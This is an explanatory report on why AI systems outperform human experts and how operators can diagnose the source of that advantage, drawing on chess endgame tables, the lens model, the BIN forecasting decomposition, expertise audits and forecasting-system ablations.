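# When an AI system outperforms its human operators: finding out why, and what to do when the reasons cannot be put in human terms

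## What is the problem, and where can a system's advantage come from?

An AI system outperforms its human operators when it does a stated job better, by a stated measure, than the human experts who do or supervise that job. In this report, an operator is a person who uses or supervises the system and is responsible for stepping in when it goes wrong. The performance advantage is the measured margin by which the system beats the experts. Chess programs have had an advantage over the best human players since the late 1990s, and researchers have since measured one on particular tasks in forecasting, medicine and mathematics. This becomes a problem when nobody can explain the advantage. The operator then has to decide what to do with an answer she would not have given herself, and she may be unable to decide in the usual way, by asking for the reasons and judging them.

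### Thompson's table

An unusually clear early case dates from 1977, when Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, brought a chess program to a conference in Toronto. The program played only one ending, king and queen against king and rook. With correct play, the side with the queen wins from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters ordinarily expect to win it against anyone. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes the demonstration. The program played the side with the rook, and Thompson invited two International Masters at the conference to show how the queen wins. They were Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. They tried many times and failed, although they could have won from every position they faced.

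The program played by looking up the current position in a table and making the move stored there. It contained no chess strategy. To build the table, Thompson had the computer work out the best move for every possible arrangement of the four pieces, about four million of them. The computer started from positions where the outcome was already settled, found the positions one move before those, and repeated this step until none remained. In a lost position, the stored move was the one that delayed defeat the longest.

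The program's moves looked strange to the masters. Players learn that in this ending the defender must never separate king and rook, because the rook needs the king's protection against the queen. The program repeatedly separated them, because the backward calculation had found a precise line of play in which the rook lasted longer alone. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind this, but the answer was always "It's in the table," because neither Thompson nor the program could supply one.

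Other strong players had the same experience. ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, an eyewitness account, describes players at a New Jersey tournament, which it dates to the early 1980s, who called the win "quite easy" and then failed repeatedly. The American grandmaster Walter Browne played against the table in 1978, starting from a position that perfect play wins within 31 moves. After 45 moves he saw that he would not finish within the 50 that the rules of chess allow. He studied the ending, and later that month he won the rook from a different position on the fiftieth move. So a person could learn barely enough of what was in the table to win.

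Nothing practical depended on the chess, but Michie and Johnston worry about the same kind of table in a control room. They think a table of facts would at worst exasperate people. A chemist who is given the name of a compound with no explanation would be annoyed, and might even build a new theory to account for it. But a table that pairs situations with actions could run a factory, a transport network or an air defense system. They imagine two supervisors whose job is to take over by hand if such a system malfunctions. One day it does the industrial or military equivalent of separating its king and rook, and the supervisors ask each other whether this is a fault. When they ask the system, it gives them the same answer over and over, a phrase Michie and Johnston take from Socrates' complaint about written words.

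To supervisors, an odd but correct action looks the same as a malfunction. They lose the advantage the system was installed to provide if they override a correct action, and they fail at their one job if they let a fault continue. A better system does not make this easier, because the further it outperforms them, the more often it will do things they would not have done, and the less they can infer from being surprised.

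### Inside a neural network

Thompson could at least say exactly how each entry got into his table. Most current AI systems are neural networks, and their makers can't give a comparable account. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. The designers choose the layout and a training procedure, which changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs score well on examples or, in a game, until the program wins. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess this way, starting with only the rules and playing against itself. A chess player who read through its weights would learn nothing about chess.

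When a network receives an input, such as a chess position, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called that layer's internal representation of the position. Much of the research on what these systems have learned consists of looking for patterns in these lists.

Researchers mostly look for concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps to solve a task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who has learned what a beak is can use the idea to recognize birds. To test whether something is a concept, they pass it to another learner and see whether that learner gets better at the task. This report uses the word similarly, for a unit of knowledge that helps to solve new cases and can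 be passed to another learner. An entry in Thompson's table is not a concept in this sense, because it helps with only one position.

The operators' terms are the concepts and vocabulary that operators already use to think about the task. For Berliner and Day, these included driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Machine-only knowledge is knowledge that the system uses and that no human expert yet has.

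To find out whether a network's internal representations carry a given concept, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from the numbers the network computes internally. For example, they might label several thousand chess positions by whether the king is exposed, record the network's internal numbers for each position, and train the probe to predict the label from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the representations carry the concept in a form the probe can read. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although AlphaZero was trained without any human games. A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the concept when it picks a move.

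An explanation of a system's output is faithful if it describes what produced that output. A chess commentator might say that a program moved its queen to protect the king. The move may well do that, but if the program chose it because a search through two million continuations gave it a slightly higher score than the alternatives, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

### Cause, correctness and comprehension

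An operator who asks why the system did something may want to know what caused the output, whether it is right, or what reason for it she could follow herself. With a machine, an answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. It is easy to assume that it does, because a good human colleague often answers all three in one reply.

In Thompson's case the cause is completely known and, given the rules of chess, the move is certainly right, yet there was nothing for Berliner and Day to understand. A later chess program shows this gap between knowing a cause and understanding it more plainly, because its parts were all familiar. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports an experiment by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan on the ending of king and rook against king and knight. The task was to decide whether the side with the rook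 has a move after which, whatever the reply, it can capture the knight or give checkmate. Masters take up to half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan described each position by 49 features he had worked out himself, and gave 715 examples to a program that builds decision trees, which are branching sequences of simple tests. In 34 seconds the program produced a tree with 177 nodes. The tree was as accurate as the best search program Quinlan could write by hand after months of work, and ran five times as fast.

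Then a chess master looked at the tree and could make nothing of it. Michie calls the result "a total blackout", without even a few glimmers of sense, and his group in Edinburgh repeatedly saw the same thing with other chess material. Yet each test in the tree used a feature that a person had defined, and the path through the tree explained each answer completely and faithfully. A program that searches ahead has the same problem on a larger scale. It can print every line it considered, but the printout may run to a hundred million positions. Michie and Johnston used the term "human window" for the narrow range of designs that people can follow.

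The opposite also occurs. Investigators may establish exactly what a system responds to, and it may be easy to understand, but the output may be wrong because the system responds to it. A long record of correct answers is therefore evidence about whether the next answer is right, but little evidence about why the system answers as it does. A fluent explanation in the operators' terms may not establish either.

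### Five sources of advantage

How much an operator loses by not knowing the reasons depends on where the system's advantage comes from. There are five main possibilities. The examples are invented, except the one about chess.

- Less noise with the same cues. Noise is variation in judgments that is unrelated to the right answer. A radiologist calls a scan suspicious on Monday and clear on Friday, while a program that relies on the same features grades it the same way both times.
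- Additional information. Information here means whatever in the inputs bears on the right answer, whether or not anyone makes use of it. A hospital alarm takes in hourly nursing records that the consulting doctor never opens.
- More computation. Thompson's chess machine Belle, which held little chess knowledge, examined several million future positions for each move and could beat 499 of every 500 players in the world, by Michie and Johnston's reckoning.
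- New concepts. A player who studies a program's games picks up a way of placing her pieces that no book describes, and wins with it in positions the program never played.
- A shortcut or a flawed test. A shortcut is a signal that predicts the answer in the test data but fails when conditions change. A program recognizes diseased plants by the color of the soil in the one field where they grew, and fails on plants from any other field.

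Thompson's table got its advantage from computation, since the masters could see the whole board and knew the rules, and the table used no other information. Many systems draw on several sources of advantage together, and a label such as "computation" then describes a kind of case more than the whole system.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero work, gives a shorter list of three origins of superhuman ability: pure computational power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. It sets the first aside and groups the other two as "super-human knowledge". Its example of computational power is early chess engines, which used human chess knowledge and won by considering far more variations than a person can.

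The shorter list leaves out three explanations, two of which matter little in chess. Both players see the entire board, so neither has additional information, and the rules decide who has won, so there is little room for a flawed test. The third, noise, does affect chess. A tired grandmaster can overlook in the evening what she would have seen in the morning, and some part of any engine's advantage must come from never being tired. Leaving noise out still makes sense, because Schut and colleagues wanted knowledge they could teach to grandmasters, and steadiness is hard to teach. But in medicine or forecasting, all three explanations should be considered early, and anyone who started with their list would miss them.

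Merging the other two categories costs less, as a case from farming shows. In the mid-1970s researchers in Illinois built two sets of rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases from 35 descriptors of the plant. They drew one set out of a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, by questioning him. A program derived the other from 307 diagnosed cases. Michie gives the results on 376 new plants: Jacobsen's rules were right 83 percent of the time, and the program's rules got a single plant wrong. Jacobsen worked on his rules until they reached 93 percent, then gave up and adopted the program's rules as his own reference. (The 83 percent measures the rules he could put into words. Michie's own argument was that experts can state only part of their skill, so Jacobsen may have diagnosed plants better than his rules did.)

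None of the other sources accounts for this gap. Both sets of rules worked from the same descriptions, written rules can be applied the same way every time, and the better set took little computation to apply. Schut and colleagues would presumably call it a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge. But the rules also solved new cases and could be taught to another learner, Jacobsen, so they count as new concepts by the definition above. It matters little to an operator whether the knowledge was new or only the way of combining it, because she can adopt the rules in either case.

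### What "the same information" means

Additional information is hard to distinguish from other sources of advantage because it is not obvious what it means for two people to have the same information. Suppose two chess players look at the same board, and one sees that White wins in six moves while the other does not. Both can see everything that settles the question, so in that sense they have the same information, but the first can derive a fact from it that the second cannot.

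Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this ambiguity into a definition. Their example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In standard information theory, which Claude Shannon founded, the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To a reader without that power they carry practically none. So Xu and colleagues measure information relative to an observer, whom they describe by a set V of prediction methods available to that observer. For a question Y and evidence X, the usable information is

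Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

Here Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise any method in V can achieve when it sees the evidence, and Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest achievable without it. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the method gave to the true answer.

For example, suppose half the positions in a test are wins for White and the task is to say which ones. Without seeing the board, nobody can do better than even odds, which means one bit of surprise per position. A perfect table gives the right answer with certainty, so the surprise is zero and the table extracts the full bit. If the best a player can do is call each position with 90 percent confidence and be right 90 percent of the time, her average surprise is 0.47 bits, so she extracts 0.53 bits from the same board.

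If V contains every possible method, the definition becomes Shannon's again, and the difference between the player and the table disappears. In Shannon's theory, no calculation on the evidence can increase the information it carries about the answer, a theorem called the data processing inequality. This does not hold for a limited observer. For example, decrypting messages adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it lets an ordinary reader understand them.

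AlphaZero raises the same puzzle about learning. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that it learned without human games, and that the rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short. Classical measures of information therefore imply that the trained network contains almost no information beyond the rules and the algorithm, although it fills megabytes and plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the assumption of unlimited computing power. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone. For anyone else, having the rules is very different from having the result of running AlphaZero for thousands of hours.

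Computation does not always produce something a learner can use, as one of their experiments shows. They trained neural networks to predict the outcome of three cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1 by a fixed rule depending on each cell and its two neighbors. The three rules are about equally short, and each ran for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells with random starting values. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the network learned quickly because it is so simple. The network made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to it. On rule 54, the network kept improving as the researchers used more computing power, and it learned a good deal of reusable structure.

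This bears on the distinction between more computation and new concepts. Finzi and colleagues use the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which small shapes appear and move across a grid. An observer with unlimited computing power would simulate every cell, but a limited one does better to learn the kinds of shapes and how each moves. These are concepts in the sense used here. This would mean that a reasoner forms concepts when it cannot compute everything. Thompson's computer could compute all four million positions of its chess ending, and the resulting table contains no concepts. No computer can do this for all of chess, so AlphaZero's network had to learn something more compact.

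The ambiguity also affects probes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about a fact but encode it in such a tangled form that little of it is usable. When a probe fails to find a concept, the concept may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

### When the operator disagrees

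If an operator has studied a case and reached a different answer from the system's, what she should do next depends on where the system's advantage comes from.

If the system does better because it is less noisy, its answer is roughly what she and her colleagues would say on average, without the day-to-day variation. She should usually defer to it, unless the system's inputs lack a fact about this case, because consistency can't make up for missing information. An easy check is to have a colleague judge the case without seeing either answer.

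When a system's advantage comes from information its operator lacks, her disagreement is unsurprising because she is judging from less. She should check the system's input to find out which extra record or measurement changed its answer, and whether that data is currently reliable. Seeing the data may well change her mind, but she may also find a fault, such as a disconnected sensor.

When a system's advantage comes from computation, the operator's sense that a move looks wrong is weak evidence, as Berliner and Day found. She may still be able to confirm the result without repeating the search, because some answers are easier to verify than to find. She can also check whether the problem was described completely. Thompson's table was perfect because the rules of chess define the whole problem, but a program that schedules trains or aircraft works from a description that may have left something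 out.

Her position is hardest when the system's advantage comes from new concepts. Her training doesn't help her understand the system's reason, and a disagreement could reflect either knowledge that only the system has or a plain error. She has to rely on how the system did in earlier disagreements of the same kind, if anyone has kept a record. When the stakes allow it, she can also try to learn from the disagreement, as Jacobsen did with the soybean rules.

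When the system relies on a shortcut, the advice is reversed, and she should overrule the system. Her disagreement is most useful when something has recently changed, such as the equipment or the mix of patients, because that is when a shortcut stops working. Overruling one diagnosis is not enough, because if the system relied on the soil in the photographs, every diagnosis from the new field is suspect, including the ones she agreed with.

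In practice, the operator seldom knows which source she is dealing with. The two supervisors did not, because what they saw fitted a deep calculation, a new concept, and a fault equally well. Michie thought a black box tolerable in some applications and unacceptable in others, such as the control of nuclear power stations or missile warning. That distinction takes sensible account of the stakes, but it does not help an operator who already has an opaque system in front of her and a minute to decide. She needs to know the source of the advantage beforehand, and for the kind of case at hand, because the same system may beat her by steadiness on routine cases and by a shortcut on rare ones.

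## How can one test whether the system uses the experts' information better or uses other information?

An operator can learn much about why a system outperforms experts without examining its internal workings. She needs a record of past cases that shows the inputs, the experts' judgments, the system's answers and the outcomes. Some of the methods come from psychology, where researchers have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s and found that the formulas usually do better. Psychologists therefore had to ask early on how such simple formulas could outperform experts.

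### Models of the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he built a linear model, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the products. He chose the weights to reproduce that psychologist's judgments, without using the true diagnoses. These models generally predicted the true diagnoses more accurately than the psychologists they imitated, even when he built the models on a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

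The formula is more accurate than the psychologist, even though everything in it came from her, because it applies her usual weights the same way every time. She sometimes departs from those weights, and most of her departures are noise.

It also drops anything valuable in the departures, such as a well-founded sense that two scores mean something different together than apart. Goldberg found that the psychologists had some skill of this kind, but for most of them it added less accuracy than they lost by being inconsistent.

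A formula copied from an expert can succeed without showing that she weighted the cues well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, by Dawes, groups such formulas with others whose weights were not optimized, including those with weights picked by intuition. In 1974, Dawes and a colleague showed that even random weights could beat clinicians, provided that each cue counted in the right direction. The expert's formula may therefore do well because it adds up relevant cues consistently, regardless of which ones she thought mattered most.

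Researchers can compare an AI system with a model of the judge, a formula that imitates the experts' judgments but applies the same rule to every case. Suppose a bank's program is better than its loan officers at predicting which borrowers will repay. The bank can build a formula that imitates the officers' predictions from the same application forms. If the formula predicts repayment as well as the program does, consistency is enough to explain the program's advantage. If the program does clearly better, something besides consistency is contributing.

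### The lens model equation

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, puts numbers on this comparison. The researcher lists the cues available in each case and fits two linear formulas to them. One formula predicts the true outcome, and the other predicts the expert's judgment. Each formula misses something, and what it misses in each case is the residual. The expert's accuracy then splits into two terms:

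r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

All five symbols are correlations, so 1 means that two quantities move together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

- r is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes, which is her accuracy.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula that predicts them. It measures how well anyone could do with a weighted sum of these cues. (The e stands for environment.)
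- Rs is the correlation between her judgments and the formula that predicts them. It measures how closely she sticks to a weighted sum. (The s stands for subject.)
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it measures how well her weights match the best ones.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It is above zero if her departures from her own formula tend to go in the right direction.

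A loan officer might have G = 0.9, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0.1, in a business where Re = 0.6. The first term is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432, and the second is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. Her accuracy r is their sum, 0.48.

The formula that imitates her always applies the same weights, so its Rs is 1, the second term vanishes, and its accuracy is G·Re = 0.54. The best possible linear formula has an accuracy of 0.60. Suppose the bank's program also scores 0.60, which is 0.12 more than the officer. Consistency would account for half of that lead and better weights for the other half, so the bank would have no reason yet to suspect that the program uses anything the officer lacks. A program that scored 0.70 would have to combine the cues in ways that a weighted sum can't express, or use information that is not among the listed cues.

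According to the equation, this officer would outperform the formula that imitates her if C were above 0.225, that is, if her departures from the formula were right often enough to outweigh her inconsistency.

Rs and C are both ambiguous. A low Rs may mean that the officer is erratic, or that she consistently follows a rule that is not a weighted sum. The bank can find out which by giving her some of the same applications again a few weeks later. A positive C may mean that she combines the cues in a valid nonlinear way, or that she has noticed something that is not on the list, such as the applicant's manner in an interview. The equation can't separate these two explanations, so it can't show whether she reads the same information better or has other information.

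It also depends on the list of cues. Researchers can list the cues in a questionnaire, but they can hardly list those available to someone who forecasts a war from the newspapers.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, developed a method that needs no list of cues. It requires only probability forecasts by groups of people on many yes-or-no questions, together with the outcomes. Their BIN model imagines that all the signals that bear on an event, past and future, add up to a single number Z\*, and that the event happens if Z\* is positive. A forecaster samples some of these signals, along with some irrelevant ones, and her overall impression is another number, Z. Nobody observes Z or Z\*. The method estimates how they are related from the pattern of forecasts and outcomes, and defines three quantities:

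- Bias is the difference between the means, E[Z] − E[Z\*]. A forecaster with positive bias gives probabilities that are too high on average.
- Information is the covariance, Cov(Z, Z\*), which measures how far her impression moves with the truth. The model sets the variance of Z\* to 1, so information runs from 0 to 1, and 1 amounts to omniscience.
- Noise is the residual variance, Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*), which is the variation in her impressions that has nothing to do with the outcome.

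Information in this sense includes only what ends up in the forecasts, so it is narrower than the information in the inputs. "Measured information" is a clearer name for it.

Satopää and colleagues illustrate the definitions by applying them directly to the probabilities in a game. A researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who doesn't know either result should always say 0.25. If she learns the first result, she says 0 if it was tails and 0.5 if it was heads. Her forecasts still average 0.25, but they now have a variance of 0.0625. Their covariance with the outcome is also 0.0625, so all of their variation is information and her noise is zero.

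A second forecaster hears the results of two flips and believes that both count, although one of them comes from an unrelated coin. She says 1 when she hears two heads and 0 otherwise. Her forecasts also average 0.25, so she has no bias. Their variance is much larger, 0.1875, but the covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, because she too knows the result of one relevant flip. Her noise is the difference, 0.125. She has exactly as much information as the first forecaster and does worse, since she can't tell which part of what she heard is irrelevant. (Bias would enter if a forecaster thought the coin came up heads 60 percent of the time. With no news of the flips she would always say 0.36.)

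The estimates depend on the model's assumption that forecasters don't know how biased and noisy they are. If they did know, they would correct for it, and nobody could separate the components using the corrected forecasts.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The organizers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probabilistic reasoning, and some to teams that discussed their forecasts. Each year they named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters" and let them work together. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if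 not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

The table covers forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. The last three columns give the share of the first group's Brier score that the model attributes to each kind of improvement. These shares come from the fitted model, so they do not add up exactly to the observed change.

| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
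|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained to trained individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals to trained teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams to superforecasters | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals to superforecasters | 0.19 to 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The course worked almost entirely by making people's judgments less noisy, although it was meant to cure biases such as the neglect of base rates. According to the model, noise reduction also explains most of the superforecasters' advantage, whereas earlier accounts had stressed their eye for subtle clues.

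Superforecasters were much less noisy than untrained individuals, but they were also much better informed, with nearly twice the measured information (0.60 against 0.32). The percentages in that last finding therefore do not mean that their information hardly mattered. They depend on the rule used to divide credit among the three components. Better information helps little when noise is high, so the benefit of improving one component depends on the state of the others. Satopää and colleagues account for this by averaging the results over every order in which the three could improve. In their own illustration, a forecaster with no information and unlimited noise becomes perfect, and the rule gives noise three quarters of the credit, although perfection needs both changes.

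The noise term also covers all variation that doesn't track the outcome, including patterns the model doesn't fit. To check the model, Satopää and colleagues ran a small experiment in which people predicted the moves of programs playing a repeated game. Some saw about twice as many earlier rounds, and others saw records with a few moves altered, either at random or all in the same direction. The model's estimates matched these changes.

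*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applies the model to methods of combining forecasts. A simple average works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets, where people bet on events, also reduce bias and bring together more information. This suggests a simple test for an AI system, comparing it with the average of several experts instead of with one expert at a time. If its advantage disappears, consistency probably explains it. If the advantage remains, the experts may still know more between them than their average reflects, because averaging treats all disagreement as noise. When experts disagree because each knows something different, averaging dilutes what each of them knows.

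By 2026 researchers were applying the BIN model to language models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The copies differed only in the scoring rule used to reward them. One copy was trained with the Brier score and another with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. On 965 new questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186, and these two copies both scored about 0.165.

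They had improved in different ways. Relative to the untrained model's score, the copy trained on the logarithmic rule gained 6.1 percent from less bias, 2.6 percent from less noise and 1.3 percent from more information. The copy trained on the Brier rule gained 5.8, 0.4 and 3.7 percent from the same three sources. Turtel and colleagues retrained both versions from three random starting points and again found that the Brier version had more information and more noise than the logarithmic version.

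All the copies received the same prompts, with the same news summaries, so the rise in measured information cannot have come from additional inputs at the time of the forecast. The model had presumably learned in training to get more out of the same articles. An operator therefore can't tell from a high information score in the BIN model whether the system has read something her experts haven't or has read the same material better.

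### Auditing the experts, and then the system

An expert who is less accurate than an algorithm may still have information that the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two factors, X and U, plus some randomness. The algorithm is given only X and uses it perfectly. The expert sees both factors but notes only whether each is positive or negative, and she adds some noise of her own. The algorithm can easily be more accurate, yet her judgments contain information about U that no algorithm could get from X, and a comparison of accuracy would miss it.

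Their audit looks for it as follows:

1. Find pairs of past cases that are identical, or nearly so, on every input the algorithm receives.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgments, so that each case may end up with the judgment she made about the other.
3. Count the errors in the resulting record, and repeat the procedure many times.
4. Compare the real record with the swapped ones.

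If the expert used only the algorithm's inputs, her judgments about two cases with identical inputs are interchangeable, and her real record should resemble the records made by swapping those judgments. If the real record has fewer errors than nearly all the swapped ones, she was telling apart cases that have the same inputs.

Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. A physician had to decide whether to admit each one. To help with this decision, hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which turns nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and hemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

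The physicians admitted 86 percent of the patients, although only about 42 percent had one of these outcomes, and 55 percent of their decisions were correct. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 2 would have been correct 66 percent of the time. But the physicians' caution meant that they admitted 99 percent of the patients who turned out to need admission, while the rule would have admitted 97 percent. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might have concluded that the physicians added nothing.

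The audit found that the physicians were using information beyond the nine characteristics. In 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine, swapping the decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in 2. In the rest it made no difference, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the physicians had used only the nine characteristics, the two numbers should have been about equal. None of 1,000 records made by randomly swapping decisions within pairs did as well as the real one. So no algorithm that sees only those nine inputs, however sophisticated, can reproduce everything the physicians were using. The audit doesn't identify the additional information, but Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which the score leaves out.

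Two things limit the result. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs could show anything, so the physicians' additional information is well established but affected few decisions. And a decision to admit may influence the outcome that later counts as its justification, because a patient in a hospital bed is more likely to undergo a procedure. In these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem, but the test itself assumes that judgments do not affect outcomes. (Whether physicians would improve matters by overruling the score is a separate question.)

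The audit also needs matching cases, which become scarce as the number of inputs grows. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine characteristics and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Images and texts almost never match exactly. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that no algorithm in a chosen class can tell apart. They found that radiologists could identify some healthy patients among those whom eight X-ray algorithms had all labeled sick. These radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they were reading the same input differently. With this looser matching, a positive result no longer proves that the expert has additional information.

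An operator whose system outperforms her can run the audit in reverse. Suppose the hospital alarm, which receives nursing records the consulting doctors never open, outperforms those doctors. The hospital pairs patients who are identical on everything the doctors consult, and swaps the alarm's outputs within each pair. An alarm that used only the doctors' inputs would give both patients the same output, apart from any randomness in the program, so swapping would make no systematic difference. If swapping makes the outputs less accurate, the alarm is using something the doctors don't consult. The hard part is listing what the doctors consult, because it includes conversations and impressions that nobody writes down.

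The hospital can avoid this by pairing patients by the doctors' risk judgments instead of by the doctors' inputs. It then checks whether, among patients judged to be equally at risk, the alarm's output still predicts which of them will get worse. This test is easier to carry out, but the hospital learns less from it. A positive result means that the alarm adds something to the doctors' judgments, but it could be doing so by using other information or by making better use of theirs.

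### Combining the two

A common way to test the same thing is to take a weighted average of the experts' forecast and the system's, and see whether it does better than either. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares a language-model system of that name, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, with prices on a prediction market. A contract on such a market pays a fixed sum if an event happens, so its price is in effect the traders' joint estimate of the probability. The system runs ten language-model agents, each of which searches the news and makes its own forecast. A supervising agent then looks up the points they disagree on. Because language models hedge too much, a final step moves the probability away from 50 percent.

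On 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology, the system had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. But combining the two improved on the market alone. The best weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on the market and one third on the system, scored 0.106. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because they cover only 322 events, each at five different dates.

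On a set of 76 easier questions, by contrast, the system did better than the market, scoring 0.075 to the market's 0.097. A weighted average of the two scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. With so few questions, the estimate of the market's proper weight ranged from zero to 58 percent, so the traders may still have had something to add.

A gain from combining doesn't prove that the two sides have different information. Two people who have read the same newspaper and make independent random errors will also do better together than apart, because some of their errors cancel. Random error is a concern with this system, since averaging ten of its runs instead of using one lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114 on another set of questions. Cancelling errors are a less convincing explanation in the comparison with the market, because the price already reflects many traders and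 the forecast already draws on ten runs, but they would be the first thing to suspect with a single expert and a single run. A simple control is to combine the expert with a second expert and see whether the gain is just as large.

### Matching and removing inputs

Testing whether an advantage comes from additional inputs requires changing the inputs. The hospital in the earlier example could run the alarm without the nursing records and give the records to the doctors. If the alarm keeps its advantage without the records, the advantage comes from the inputs it shares with the doctors. If it loses its advantage without them, and the doctors catch up once they have them, the doctors had only lacked access. If the doctors have the records but don't catch up, the alarm also uses them better than people can, at least without practice.

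Alur and colleagues tested how much AIA Forecaster relies on one input by switching off its news search. In August 2025, they had the system forecast events that were still undecided, without access to market prices. On the 64 questions that were settled within days, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while the market's was 0.111. With only 64 questions, the system's small lead over the market could easily be luck. Its performance depended heavily on recent news, which the traders could also read. Since the system has no private source, any lead over the traders would have to come from finding more of the news or using it better.

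The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Without search, the system did worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by always answering 50 percent. Its final step may be part of the reason, because it moves probabilities toward 0 or 1, which worsens the score when they rest on outdated knowledge. A system designed around an input can break down without it, and the drop then overstates the input's value. Training a second version without the input is a fairer test, though a more expensive one.

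Removal can also understate an input's value, when another input carries the same information. On the 76 easier questions, Alur and colleagues tested the system with and without search, and with and without the market price:

| | Without the market price | With the market price |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

They argue that the price can stand in for the news because it sums up much of it. The price does make up for part of the loss when search is off. But search improves the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, so on these questions most of what the system gained from search was not already in the price. Showing this requires testing all four combinations of search and price.

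When the test uses past events, the experimenter must also check that the additional information was available at the time, because leaked results can make a system seem to have better information than it does. A search engine that is supposed to return only older articles sometimes returns one that gives away the result. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65 percent of their search results did this. They recomputed the system's score assuming that it had no skill on the questions most affected, and the score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so the leaks did not explain its performance.

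### Limiting the search in chess and Go

In chess and Go there is no input to remove, because both players see the whole board. The program does more computation than a human player, so the experimenter limits that instead. In a program like AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then checks them by playing out thousands of continuations. The experimenter can cut the search back in stages, until the program plays whichever move the network rates highest. At each stage the program plays a series of games against opponents of known strength. Any strength that remains without the search comes from what the network has learned, and the rest came from computation during the game.

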